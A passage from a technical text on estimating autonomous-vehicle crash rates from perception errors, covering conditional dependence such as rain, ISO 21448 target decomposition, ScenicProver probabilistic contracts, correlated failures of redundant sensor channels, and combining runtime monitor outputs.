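A perception error counts only if it changes the planner's safety decision, by preventing an emergency manoeuvre that the car needs or causing one that it doesn't. For a car following another, a safety-critical miss occurs when the true gap is below the safe following distance but perception reports a gap above it. If perception misses the vehicle ahead completely, the reported gap counts as infinite. A safety-critical ghost is the reverse, a reported gap below the safe distance when the true gap is above it. Errors in distance and speed can be either misses or ghosts.

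Even a safety-critical miss does no harm if the vehicle ahead is pulling away. The crash rate $\lambda$ therefore also depends on the probability of being in a dangerous situation, which is one in which the error causes a collision:

$$\lambda = \lambda_{\text{miss}}\,p_{\text{miss}} + \lambda_{\text{ghost}}\,p_{\text{ghost}}, \qquad \text{MTBF} = \frac{1}{\lambda}$$

Here $\lambda_{\text{miss}}$ and $\lambda_{\text{ghost}}$ are errors per hour, and $p_{\text{miss}}$ and $p_{\text{ghost}}$ are the probabilities of a situation where that kind of error is dangerous. Oboril and colleagues leave out planning errors because they expect Responsibility-Sensitive Safety to prevent them when perception is correct. This expectation holds only while other road users stay within the assumed limits.

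They applied the formula to highway driving, using 150 hours of drone recordings of traffic in Germany. They counted a situation as dangerous if the vehicle ahead was braking or the car behind was less than five seconds from hitting it.

| Speed | Share of driving time | Probability of a dangerous situation | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80–100 km/h | 0.234 | 0.308 | 0.072 |
| 100–130 km/h | 0.640 | 0.176 | 0.113 |
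| 130–180 km/h | 0.126 | 0.115 | 0.014 |
| Total | 1.000 | | 0.199 |

If the miss rate is the same at all speeds, about one miss in five leads to a crash. The paper once gives this fraction as 0.176, but its results use 0.199. To reach a million hours between crashes, perception may make at most $10^{-6}/0.199 \approx 5\times10^{-6}$ safety-critical misses an hour. Oboril and colleagues summarise this as an error rate below $10^{-5}$, but a rate just under $10^{-5}$ would allow a crash about every 500,000 hours. Human drivers on German highways had one crash with severe or fatal injuries per 130,000 hours in 2019, assuming an average speed of 100 km/h.

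False alarms do not contribute to this result. In the recorded traffic, a false alarm would have to cause hard braking for more than a second to have noticeable consequences. At 130 km/h, a one-second false alarm leads to a severe collision only if the vehicle behind is less than 20 metres away.

Oboril and colleagues also calculated a crash rate from the errors of PointPillars, a published lidar detector. In 1.4 hours of recordings by the ride-hailing company Lyft, the detector had three severe misses, lasting 17 images in total. Counting each image as a miss gives 12.1 misses an hour, and multiplying by the highway probabilities gives a severe crash about every 25 minutes. This figure does not predict a real car's crash rate, because the detector was a research system without cameras or radar, and the calculation assumed that every vehicle ahead was stationary and that the car drove at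 the speed limit.

The calculation also treats each image as a separate error. Counting the three misses as three events gives one crash in about 2.3 hours, so the choice of unit alone changes the result almost sixfold. Oboril and colleagues acknowledge the problem and planned to include the duration of errors in later work.

Counting events isn't quite right either, because a long error has more time to run into a dangerous situation. Suppose that errors begin $\lambda_e$ times an hour and last $d_e$, while dangerous situations begin $\mu$ times an hour and last $d_s$. If both are rare and their timing is independent, they overlap about

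$$\lambda_e\,\mu\,(d_e + d_s)$$

times an hour. The simple product contains only the part with $d_s$. If dangerous situations last ten seconds, a one-second error raises the result by a tenth, but a sensor blinded for a minute raises it sevenfold.

### When errors and danger have a common cause

Oboril and colleagues state that perception errors and dangerous situations can be considered independent. Rain is a reason to doubt this, because it degrades cameras and lidar and also makes driving more dangerous by lengthening braking distances and hiding the road behind spray.

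Suppose it rains during 10% of driving hours, with the following illustrative rates:

| | Dry | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| Share of hours | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Safety-critical misses per hour | $10^{-5}$ | $10^{-3}$ |
| Probability of a dangerous situation | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Contribution to crashes per hour | $9\times10^{-8}$ | $10^{-5}$ |

Multiplying the average miss rate, $1.09\times10^{-4}$ an hour, by the average danger probability, 0.019, gives about $2.1\times10^{-6}$ crashes an hour. Calculating the crash rate separately for each weather condition and then adding the results gives about $1.0\times10^{-5}$, almost five times as many. The mean time between crashes falls from about 480,000 hours to 99,000. The car would be much safer than human drivers on German highways at the first rate but less safe at the second.

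The gap between the two results is the covariance of the error rate $\lambda_e$ and the danger probability $p$, which measures how far they rise and fall together:

$$E[\lambda_e p] = E[\lambda_e]\,E[p] + \mathrm{Cov}(\lambda_e,p)$$

The danger probability averages 1.9% over all moments, but 9.3% over the moments when perception makes errors, which are mostly in the rain.

The model can handle this because its full version has a separate branch for each type of driving and each range of speeds, and an engineer can add branches for weather. Independence then has to hold only within each branch. The branches also make the evidence easier to reuse. For a city where it rains during 30% of driving hours, the same figures give $3.0\times10^{-5}$ crashes an hour without new tests, as long as the rain and the traffic during it are similar.

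Every branch needs its own data. When data are scarce, Oboril and colleagues advise using fewer, broader categories, for example by not separating day from night. They say this makes the estimate less precise. But if errors and danger both increase at night, merging day and night also makes the estimate too low, and more data of the same kind won't correct it.

Splitting by weather also has a limit, because heavy spray behind a lorry can raise both rates within the rain branch. If engineers know the average miss rate but not when the misses occur, the safe assumption is that every miss coincides with danger. In this example, this assumption gives $1.09\times10^{-4}$ crashes an hour, about ten times the result from treating the weather conditions separately.

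The traffic data also describe human drivers, but an automated car that keeps longer gaps or brakes unexpectedly will encounter a different number of dangerous situations. Even for human driving, there may be too few recordings. Oboril and colleagues found that the distribution of speeds still changed noticeably with each recording they added.

### Letting one module's failures depend on another's

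Oboril and Buerkle later worked with Popov, Strigini and others on a more detailed model that drops part of the independence assumption, published in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025). They note that an especially hazardous environment may also be especially hard for perception, and that perception errors can create hazards. Their model divides driving into eight conditions, according to whether the car is at a junction, whether it is travelling faster than 15 metres per second, and whether there is a hazard that requires braking. The planner can have one failure rate for hazards that perception detects in time and a higher one for those it detects late.

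In one set of runs, perception was perfect and the planner failed at a rate of $10^{-5}$ per hour of hazardous driving. The probability of a crash within 9,100 hours, or just over a year of continuous driving, was above 3%. In another set, perception at first missed one hazard in 1,000 and the planner handled the rest perfectly, which gave a probability of about 0.2%. When Popov and colleagues combined both kinds of failure, the crash probability depended almost entirely on how often the planner failed to handle hazards detected in time.

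That finding depends heavily on values Popov and colleagues chose for illustration. In the combined runs, the planner's failure rate after a late detection was at most $10^{-3}$ per hour. For a hazard lasting five seconds, the crash probability is then about one in a million, so late detection is almost harmless in these runs. In Tempe, by contrast, late recognition left the car unable to stop within its braking limits. Popov and colleagues varied such parameters because they had no data for them, and they call reliable estimation an open question. They see the model mainly as a tool for early design tasks, such as dividing the permitted failures among modules.

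### Dividing the target among the modules

To set requirements for modules, engineers start with the vehicle-level target and work backwards. For a target of $10^{-6}$ crashes an hour, a developer might allow $5\times10^{-7}$ for misses, $10^{-7}$ for ghosts, $3\times10^{-7}$ for prediction and planning, and $10^{-7}$ for hardware faults. By the union bound, the total is at most $10^{-6}$ even if the failures are linked, provided that the list covers every cause of a crash and each limit applies to the same driving conditions. Dividing the allowance for misses by the highway figure of 0.199 gives a limit of $2.5\times10^{-6}$ safety-critical misses an hour. The developer chooses the shares and can give more to the module that is hardest to improve.

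Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, describe how ISO 21448 carries this division further. If $A$ is the acceptable rate of harm, the acceptable rate $R$ of a hazardous behaviour is

$$R = \frac{A}{P(E\mid HB)\;P(C\mid E)\;P(S\mid C)}$$

The denominator contains the probabilities that the behaviour $HB$ occurs in circumstances $E$ where it could do harm, that nobody can then control the situation ($C$), and that the outcome is severe ($S$).

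Suppose the acceptable rate of serious rear-end crashes caused by needless emergency braking is $10^{-8}$ an hour. If another vehicle is close behind in 10% of cases, its driver cannot avoid a collision in 20% of those, and 5% of the collisions are serious, then 0.001 of needless emergency stops cause a serious crash. Dividing the acceptable crash rate by 0.001 gives an acceptable rate of one needless emergency stop per 100,000 hours. By the 3/p rule, showing with 95% confidence that the car meets this rate takes 300,000 hours without a needless emergency stop, while showing that it meets the crash rate directly takes 300 million hours without a serious crash.

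Measuring an event earlier in the chain can shorten the test again. An emergency-braking system sometimes falsely predicts a collision but does not brake. If at most one false prediction in 100 leads to braking, testers need only show that false predictions occur less than once in 1,000 hours, which takes 3,000 hours without one. But the one-in-100 figure needs its own evidence. Betschinske and colleagues discuss taking it from recordings made with earlier vehicles, which is valid only if the new system produces the same kinds of false predictions on those recordings. ISO 21448 has also adopted the method of Vaicenavicius and colleagues.

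The formula has several weaknesses. Betschinske and colleagues point out that it does not include confidence levels, so the probabilities in the denominator look more certain than they are. They also draw on *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023). The formula covers only one hazardous behaviour, so engineers have to add the contributions if several behaviours can cause the same harm. The probabilities can also depend on the car itself. For example, a new planner that brakes later may change how often somebody is close behind.

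Shared conditions cause the same error when a target crash rate is converted into a permitted miss rate. In the rain example, dividing a target of $10^{-6}$ crashes an hour by the average danger probability of 0.019 gives a limit of $5.3\times10^{-5}$ misses an hour. If misses were still 100 times as frequent in rain, a car that just met this limit on average would have $4.9\times10^{-6}$ crashes an hour, almost five times the target. Setting a separate limit for each weather condition avoids this. If half of the permitted crashes are allotted to dry weather and half to rain, the limits are $5.6\times10^{-5}$ misses an hour when it is dry and $5\times10^{-5}$ when it rains. Perception already meets the dry limit but has to improve 20-fold in rain. The developer can also exclude rain from the operational design domain, which leaves $10^{-7}$ crashes an hour.

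Betschinske and colleagues assessed ten ways of reducing road testing, including these decompositions. They concluded that each had gaps or other substantial shortcomings and that none could fully replace road testing.

### Probabilistic contracts in ScenicProver

In the calculations so far, engineers combine the numbers by hand. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that combines them automatically and records which evidence supports which claim. Each module's contract also has a probability $p$ and a confidence $c$. A contract with $p=0.99$ and $c=0.999$ holds in at least 99% of runs, according to a method that is right at least 99.9% of the time.

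The evidence can take three forms. The tool can test a module in simulation, using traffic scenes drawn at random from a written description. It can accept a mathematical proof, and if the proof checker Lean verifies it, the contract gets a probability of 1. Or the user can enter an assumption, such as a manufacturer's specification, with a stated probability and confidence.

When the system needs two contracts to hold together, the tool calculates

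$$p = p_1 + p_2 - 1, \qquad c = c_1 c_2$$

The rule for $p$ is the union bound, so it allows failures of the two modules to be linked. The rule for $c$ assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent. For contracts that cover different conditions, the tool can take a weighted average. If contract 1 applies when condition $A$ holds and contract 2 applies otherwise,

$$p = p_1\,P(A) + p_2\,\big(1-P(A)\big)$$

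This is the same calculation as for dry and wet weather.

Vin and colleagues tried the tool on a simulated car that must stay more than 5 metres behind the vehicle ahead, at speeds of up to 5.4 metres per second (19 km/h). A radar, a laser sensor and a camera each estimate the distance, and the car uses the middle value. The assumed specifications guarantee an error of at most 0.1 metres for the radar if the vehicle ahead is at least 1.8 metres wide, and for the laser sensor if there is no rain or snow. The camera has no guarantee.

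When both conditions hold, two of the three estimates are within 0.1 metres of the truth, so the middle one must be too. This proof covers 35% of the scenes, and the tool could spend its whole testing time on the other 65%. In eight hours it completed 3,643 valid runs, and the distance error exceeded 0.1 metres in 197 of them. Together with the proof, this shows that perception keeps its contract in at least 95.59% of runs. Vin and colleagues assumed that the brakes deliver the expected deceleration with a probability of 99%, and proved that the controller brakes fully when the measured distance is too short. The result for the whole car is

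$$95.59\% + 99\% - 100\% = 94.59\%$$

with a confidence of 99.8%. Without the sensor specifications, eight hours of testing gave 91.55%. Vin and colleagues describe this baseline as testing the system as a whole, but it used the same proof for the controller and the same 99% for the brakes. The improvement therefore comes from not having to test perception in the conditions that the specifications cover.

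More testing would not help much, because perception broke its contract in 5.4% of the tested runs. The car's true safety could be considerably higher than 94.59%, since a distance error of 0.2 metres breaks the contract but rarely brings the car within 5 metres of the vehicle ahead.

The independence assumption makes little difference in this calculation. Adding the chances of error (the union bound), as Vaicenavicius and colleagues do, also gives a confidence of 99.8%. Treating failures of perception and brakes as independent would raise 94.59% only to 94.63%. When a single failure is enough to break the argument, engineers can use the union bound and get only a slightly lower confidence. Independence becomes critical when several things must fail together, as with the five images of one object.

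The manufacturers' specifications matter more, and the calculation treats them as certain. If each sensor met its specification in only 99% of the runs it covers, the proved part would hold in at least 98% of its runs, and the overall result would fall by about 0.7 percentage points. All the tests also come from a simulator. Vin and colleagues leave the difference between simulation and reality to future work, and the 99.8% confidence does not account for it.

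The other case study, a drone flying along a wall in wind, shows how the method scales. The proof covered 53% of the scenes, and eight hours of tests on the rest produced no violations. The tool could guarantee safety in 99.81% of runs, compared with 99.61% for testing the whole drone, both at 99.9% confidence. The proof roughly halved the upper limit on the failure rate because it roughly halved the number of scenes that needed testing. To guarantee at most one failure in a million runs, the tool would still need about 3.2 million simulated flights without a violation, or 15,000 hours of computing at the same speed. Several computers could share that work, but the simulator would also have to be accurate enough for such a low failure rate to be meaningful.

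Writing the proofs may become less of an obstacle. Vin and colleagues spent significant time writing the proofs for the car by hand. For the drone, the AI coding agent Claude Code wrote them in a few minutes, and Lean checked them.

### Adding doubt about the environment

ScenicProver's guarantee applies to the scenes in its written description, and the tool does not check whether a real city resembles them. The method by Peper and colleagues, which uses ranges of perception-error rates, adds such a check. Engineers estimate these ranges from limited data, so the method also accounts for the chance that they miss the true error rates even in the original environment.

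Wider ranges make it more likely that a new environment fits, but they weaken the guarantee. In the route-following task, the guarantee was that at least 58% of runs would succeed. In four sets of 1,000 runs in the original environment, every run succeeded. The probability that the model applied was between 65% and 78% for these four sets, and zero for ten environments with large errors added. Peper and colleagues left out smaller changes because they could not tell conclusively whether those environments still fitted the model. The reported probabilities are medians over all the states in the model, so half of the states may have lower probabilities.

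Their model draws a new perception error at each step, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. The perception system is therefore much less likely to miss an object in five images in a row in the model than on a real road. ScenicProver avoids this problem by testing whole runs, in which errors can persist if the simulator reproduces them.

Doubt about the environment can also be the main limit on the final number. In the earlier example, there is a 90% probability that the model applies, and 99% of runs are safe if it does. Without further evidence, this guarantees only that $0.9 \times 0.99$, or about 89%, of runs are safe. Improving the 99% to 99.9999% would raise this only to about 90%. To meet a target of one crash in a million hours, a developer would need to be almost certain that the model applies, or have separate evidence that the car remains safe when it does not.

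## Checking whether redundant channels fail independently

When testing cannot show that one perception system is reliable enough, a developer can add another that works differently and count on the two not failing together. Each redundant route from the sensors to a decision is called a channel. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (Weast, 2020), written for Intel when it owned Mobileye, gives the simplest version of the argument. If a camera channel and a radar-lidar channel each fail once in 10,000 hours, and fail independently, both fail in the same hour once in 100 million hours. By the 3/p rule, showing each channel's rate takes about 30,000 failure-free hours, while showing the combined rate directly takes about 300 million.

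The result depends on the unit of time. With minutes instead of hours, the same multiplication gives one joint failure in 6 billion hours, because two channels seldom fail in the same minute by chance. The unit should roughly match how long a failure lasts, so an hour is cautious for brief, independent failures. Weast assumes independence without testing it.

### Voting among three channels

With only two channels, the car has no good rule for handling disagreements. If it brakes whenever either channel reports danger, one false detection can make it brake, and if it waits for both, one missed detection can stop it from braking. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore analyse three channels with a majority vote. They target $10^{-9}$ safety-critical errors per hour, a thousandth of their figure for fatal accidents per hour of human driving.

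Let $M_i$ be the event that channel $i$ has a safety-critical miss in a given hour, with a probability of at most $p$. The number $c$ limits how far any two channels depart from independence:

$$P(M_i \text{ and } M_j) \le c\,P(M_i)\,P(M_j)$$

If the misses are independent, $c$ is 1. The vote misses a danger only if at least two channels miss it, so

$$P(\text{vote misses}) \le P(M_1 \text{ and } M_2) + P(M_1 \text{ and } M_3) + P(M_2 \text{ and } M_3) \le 3cp^2$$

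The sum triple-counts the case where all three channels miss, which makes the bound more conservative. The same reasoning gives a bound of $3cp^2$ for ghosts, so by the union bound the probability of either error is at most $6cp^2$.

With $c=1$ and a target of $10^{-9}$, $p$ can be at most about $1.3\times10^{-5}$, or one miss and one ghost per 77,000 hours in each channel. Showing this takes about 230,000 error-free hours per channel, or 370,000 for 95% confidence that all six claims (two per channel) hold together. Testing the whole system directly would take 3 billion hours. A $c$ of 4 would only halve the permitted $p$, so some dependence seems tolerable, but $c$ can be as large as $1/p$, which here is 77,000.

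### Mobileye's case for near-independence

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give physical reasons to expect a small $c$. Cameras have trouble in bad weather, where radar works well. Irrelevant metal objects can confuse radar but not cameras. Fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and lidar, but they expect the camera to miss objects and the lidar to report ghosts, because its pulses reflect off particles in the air. These errors would not count as coinciding, since the analysis counts misses and ghosts separately. They add that a lidar reporting ghosts in fog would make the car drive slowly, so an unnecessary emergency stop would do little harm.

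Mobileye has since reduced the design to two channels, one for cameras and one for radar and lidar, each of which builds its own model of the surroundings. Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) describes two test fleets, each driving on one channel alone. Amnon Shashua, the chief executive, compares the chance of both channels failing together to the chance of an iPhone and an Android phone crashing at the same time. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* estimates that validation takes tens of thousands of hours per channel, compared with hundreds of millions for a system that merges its sensors early.

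The company has a commercial interest in this argument, because it presents the lighter testing burden as an advantage over competitors and sells driver assistance based on the camera channel. Neither publication reports how often the two channels fail together. A developer cannot measure this with separate fleets, because a camera car and a radar-lidar car do not meet the same pedestrian at the same moment. The developer has to run both channels on one car or on the same recordings.

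### What a small correlation does

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, describe dependence with the correlation $\rho$ between failures, which is 0 for independent channels and 1 for channels that always fail together. If two channels each fail with probability $p$,

$$P(\text{both fail}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p) \approx \rho p + p^2$$

Dividing by $p^2$ gives the connection to the earlier measure:

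$$c \approx 1 + \frac{\rho}{p}$$

For rare failures, $\rho$ is roughly the share of one channel's failures in which the other fails too. At a correlation of 0.01, the second channel fails in about one of every 100 cases where the first fails. If the channels were independent and $p$ were $1.3\times10^{-5}$, it would fail in only one of every 77,000. The correlation therefore makes joint failures about 775 times as likely, and raises the limit for the three-channel vote from one critical error in a billion hours to one in 1.3 million hours.

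Each channel has to be better to still meet the target of $10^{-9}$. The table assumes that every pair of channels has the same correlation, for misses and for ghosts.

| Correlation | Highest error rate per channel and hour | Error-free test hours per channel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.3\times10^{-5}$ | 230,000 |
| 0.0001 | $1.6\times10^{-6}$ | 1.8 million |
| 0.001 | $1.7\times10^{-7}$ | 18 million |
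| 0.01 | $1.7\times10^{-8}$ | 180 million |
| 0.1 | $1.7\times10^{-9}$ | 1.8 billion |

Gottschalk and colleagues make a similar calculation for the number of labelled images needed. Testing directly whether one perception system is safer than a human would take at least 1.5 trillion images. Using two channels would reduce this to 52 million if they were independent, but only to 37 billion if their correlation were 0.01. At their lowest estimate of the cost per image, labelling would cost 40 million euros in the first case and 29 billion in the second.

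Two channels can have such a correlation without sharing any parts. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, explain that some situations are harder than others, so one channel's failure suggests that the situation is hard and that the other may fail too. Suppose one hour in 1,000 contains a hard situation, such as a child half hidden by a van at dusk. In that hour, each channel has a 1.3% chance of failing, independently of the other, and neither fails at any other time. Each channel's overall failure rate is $1.3\times10^{-5}$ per hour, but they fail together at a rate of $0.001\times0.013^2 = 1.7\times10^{-7}$. This is 1,000 times the rate expected if their failures were independent overall, even though the correlation is only 0.013.

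### Correlations in small image tasks

Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to classify images and recorded which errors coincided. They used EMNIST, which contains handwritten letters, and CIFAR10, which contains tiny colour photographs of animals and vehicles. The pairs varied in whether the two networks shared training images, an architecture or a method of setting initial weights.

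When the networks were trained on the same images, the correlation was 0.71 for letters and 0.73 to 0.74 for photographs. Training them on separate images lowered it to 0.57 or 0.58 for letters and to 0.65 or 0.66 for photographs. Changing the architecture or the initial weights made almost no difference, so developers who train two network designs on the same data may not get independent failures.

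The correlation between the two networks' errors fell to between 0.23 and 0.45 in the most uncertain eighth of the images, ranked by the networks' uncertainty. In the most confident eighth it was close to 1, so the rare errors there were nearly always shared. A system that looks for low confidence would miss those errors.

Gottschalk and colleagues trained the networks to make different mistakes by adding a penalty for shared errors. A strong penalty lowered the correlation on letters to below 0.3, but average accuracy dropped from 91% to 72%. A mild penalty worked better, lowering the correlation to about 0.5 and raising the pair's combined accuracy by almost one percentage point.

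Different views of the same object helped more. In a test with three-dimensional digits, five networks each saw the digit from a different angle, to roughly imitate different sensors. The average correlation was about 0.25. All five were still wrong at the same time in about 3% of cases. If their errors were independent, their individual accuracies would imply about 0.1%.

These are small image tasks with error rates of roughly 10 to 35%, and Gottschalk and colleagues call the results preliminary. Cameras, lidar and radar differ physically from one another far more than two views of a digit do. A correlation measured among common errors also may not hold for errors that occur once in 77,000 hours. It could be lower if the rare errors come from quirks of one sensor, or higher if they occur only in the hardest situations.

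### Measurements on real cameras and lidar

Newer evidence comes from real driving data. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera-only and a lidar-only detector on the same scenes from nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings. For each of 187,544 labelled objects, they recorded which detector found it. Their counts give the following values for $c$ and $\rho$:

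| Distance | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss | Both, if independent | $c$ | $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% | 1.8 | 0.16 |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% | 1.5 | 0.29 |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% | 1.3 | 0.36 |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% | 1.2 | 0.51 |
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 21.3% | 1.5 | 0.40 |

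As distance grows, $c$ falls towards 1, which suggests independence, but the correlation triples. $c$ cannot be large when both detectors miss most objects, because detectors that miss 77% and 62% of objects can both miss at most 62% of them. A developer who measured a $c$ of 1.5 on weak detectors and used it in $6cp^2$ for strong ones would be assuming that the correlation shrinks as fast as the error rate. If the correlation instead stayed at 0.16, the lowest value in the table, $c$ would be about 12,000 at an error rate of $1.3\times10^{-5}$, and the second channel would reduce misses only about sixfold.

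The sensors do complement each other. For example, the camera alone found 17% of traffic cones but only 3% of trucks. Across all object types, the lidar detector found 42% of the objects that the camera detector missed. If the two detectors failed independently, it would have found 60%, its success rate on all objects.

These figures probably overstate the dependence that matters for safety. They count every labelled object in single images, including distant and mostly hidden ones that don't yet matter for planning, and they treat a badly placed detection as a miss. Both detectors were also trained on nuScenes data, and using separate training data might lower the correlation. However, the analysis does not separate the results by weather, and doing so could reveal further shared causes. Cao and colleagues leave radar to future work, so the table has no results for Mobileye's pairing of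 cameras with radar and lidar.

### Proving that the correlation is low

For two channels to deliver a system failure rate of $p_{\text{tol}}$, each needs a rate of about $\sqrt{p_{\text{tol}}}$, and the correlation must be no larger than that. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate how much data would show this in the best case, where the true correlation is zero. An estimate from $N$ observations then has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{N}$. The error, multiplied by a factor $z$ for the chosen confidence, must stay below $\sqrt{p_{\text{tol}}}$, so

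$$N \approx \frac{z^2}{p_{\text{tol}}}$$

At 95% confidence, $z^2$ is at least 2.7. A target of $10^{-9}$ an hour therefore requires about 2.7 billion hours, while testing the whole system directly requires 3 billion.

A developer could set a weaker target, such as showing that the correlation is below 0.01. Engineers could do this by examining 300 camera failures and finding the other channel working in every one. If the camera channel fails once in 77,000 hours, collecting 300 failures takes 23 million hours. This would show that the joint failure rate is below $1.3\times10^{-7}$ an hour, but driving with both channels for the same 23 million hours without a joint failure would show that directly.

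Labelling all that driving is another obstacle. *Redundant Sensor-Based Perception Sensor Reliability Estimation from Field Tests without Reference Truth* (Kryda, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tests a way to estimate the reliability of redundant sensors by comparing them with each other instead of with labels. On Waymo's public data, some estimates came close to the true values, but they changed with the method's settings.

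### Arguments that need less data

A physical argument can reduce the amount of data needed if it lists the ways each sensor fails and shows that these differ between sensors, but it covers only the causes on the list. In their review *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) describe fog and rain as weakening lidar signals as well as scattering them. A weakened signal can make the lidar miss an object, so a camera and a lidar may both miss a pedestrian in fog, contrary to what Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expected. Putting radar in the same channel as lidar helps, since bad weather affects radar much less. It does not help with causes outside the sensors, such as an error in a map that both channels use.

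Engineers can also calculate joint failures separately for each type of weather, as in the earlier rain example, and assume independence only within each type. Berk, Kroll and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors*, include both weather-related changes in the error rate and short-lived causes, such as a low sun that blinds optical sensors for a few seconds. Using synthetic data, they find that test drives can establish the reliability of a majority vote if the sensors' errors are only weakly dependent, but engineers still need evidence that this condition holds. Conditioning seems to help but not to be enough, since the correlation in Cao's figures was 0.16 within 10 metres and 0.40 overall.

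Waiting for rare failures is what makes the proof so expensive, so engineers can cause them deliberately. Possenti and colleagues provide software with 94 routines that add faults to recorded camera, lidar and radar data, at four levels of severity. The faults include damaged hardware, bad weather, sensors knocked out of alignment, software errors and combinations of these. A developer can apply the same cause to all sensors at once and count how often both channels fail. The joint failure rate from that cause is

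$$\text{occurrences per hour} \times P(\text{both channels fail} \mid \text{cause})$$

Suppose the car meets a burst of very heavy spray once every 1,000 hours, and both channels fail in one of every 1,000 bursts. Spray alone then causes $10^{-6}$ joint failures an hour, a thousand times the whole target. A few thousand simulated bursts would probably reveal this problem. It is much harder to show that spray contributes less than $10^{-10}$ joint failures an hour, because both channels would have to fail in fewer than one burst in 10 million, and the simulated spray would have to be realistic enough to support that number. Fault injection is therefore better at finding shared weaknesses than at ruling them out, and it can miss causes that nobody thought to inject.

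The most cautious approach makes no assumption about dependence. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for assessing AI systems, recommends the Fréchet bounds unless a developer has shown independence. For two channels, the upper bound on the probability that both fail is the failure probability of the better channel, because they cannot fail together more often than that channel fails. The lower bound is zero unless the two failure probabilities add up to more than 1. If each channel fails with probability $p$, the upper bound is also $p$, so adding the second channel does not improve the guarantee. A majority vote among three channels can fail more often than a single channel. If every failure affects exactly two channels, and each pair fails together with probability $p/2$, each channel fails with probability $p$ but the vote fails with probability $1.5p$. Real channels are unlikely to behave this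 way, but testing each channel alone cannot rule it out.

Between these limits, a developer can state a correlation and defend it. To claim that the second channel catches at least 90% of the first channel's failures, the developer needs to examine only about 30 of those failures and find none in which the second channel also failed. This claim lowers the estimated joint failure rate about tenfold. Physical arguments and fault injection can support it, and engineers can check it against every real failure after the car goes into service.

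Littlewood and Rushby found a case in which two channels' probabilities can be multiplied even if their failures are not independent. One channel has to be so simple that it may contain no design faults. Their example is the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, where a software system of about 100,000 lines and a much simpler hard-wired system can each shut down the reactor. If the complex channel fails on one demand in 1,000 and there is a 1% probability that the simple one has any fault, the probability that both fail on a demand is at most $0.001\times0.01 = 10^{-5}$. The multiplication is valid because whether the simple channel has a fault does not depend on which demand comes next. Assessors' doubts about the two numbers can still be linked, which Littlewood and Rushby treat separately. No learned camera or lidar network is simple enough for this argument, but it might apply to a small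 checker for the planner's paths, as long as the perception data the checker receives are correct.

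## Combining monitors with different error models

A low sun or a dirty lens can make perception unreliable within seconds, and tests before the drive do not detect when this happens. Developers therefore add monitors, which run while the car drives and estimate whether it can rely on a module or an assumption. Monitors also make errors, and their outputs mean different things, so combining them requires care.

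### What four monitors report

Suppose a car has these four monitors:

| Monitor | Output at one moment | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty of the camera image | Score of 3.1 | Distance from the training images, in arbitrary units |
| Agreement between camera and lidar | Probability of 0.97 | In labelled recordings with this much agreement, the object list was complete 97% of the time |
| Success of recent forecasts | p-value of 0.043 | A working forecaster would do this badly in 4.3% of cases |
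| Rule check on the plan | Pass | The plan keeps a safe distance from every object on the list |

Many consistency tests output only a pass or fail. In *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (2024), Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues compare the objects that a camera network and a lidar network detect inside a zone around the vehicle. The zone depends on speed and steering. They set the thresholds for an acceptable difference through trials, and tested the method on a model car in a laboratory. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) warns that calibrating such empirical thresholds does not turn them into formal guarantees.

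Even an exact rule check can pass a plan that leads straight towards a pedestrian if perception has missed her. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) adds that systems built on learned representations often lack the explicit positions and speeds that such rules need.

The p-value in the table comes from a forecaster whose regions should each contain a pedestrian's true position 90% of the time. In five of 20 recent forecasts, the pedestrian was outside the region. If the forecasts are independent, a forecaster with 90% coverage has a 4.3% chance of missing five or more times in 20.

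The p-value of 0.043 is different from the probability that the forecaster is working. Suppose the forecaster is faulty in one of 1,000 such periods and always does this badly when faulty. A million periods would then include 1,000 bad results from a faulty forecaster and about 43,000 from a working one, so the probability that the forecaster is working after such a result is still about 98%.

Averaging the four outputs, with "pass" counted as 1, gives 1.28, which is meaningless. The result depends on the units of the novelty score, and it mixes that score, where higher is worse, with a probability, where higher is better. Rescaling every output to the range from 0 to 1 would hide these problems without solving them.

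Engineers can put some monitors' outputs on a common scale by converting them to p-values. If nine of 999 calibration images have a novelty score at least as high as the current image's, the p-value is (9 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.01. If a pass/fail test has a false-alarm rate of at most 2%, a failure gets a p-value of 0.02 and a pass gets 1. All these p-values test the same hypothesis, that the system and its surroundings are as they were during calibration.

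*Combining p-values via averaging* (Vovk and Wang, 2012) shows that the average of several p-values is not always a valid p-value, but that twice the average is, however the tests depend on each other. No smaller factor works in general. For p-values of 0.04 and 0.06, doubling the average gives 0.10. The Bonferroni rule, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, gives 0.08. Fisher's method gives 0.017, but it requires independent tests, and monitors watching the same scene are rarely independent. All of these rules limit false alarms, but a high combined p-value does not show that the modules are working, because the monitors may be unable to detect the fault.

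### Joining alarms

A simpler approach reduces each monitor's output to an alarm or no alarm. Suppose three monitors each miss 10% of faults and raise a false alarm in 1% of fault-free minutes.

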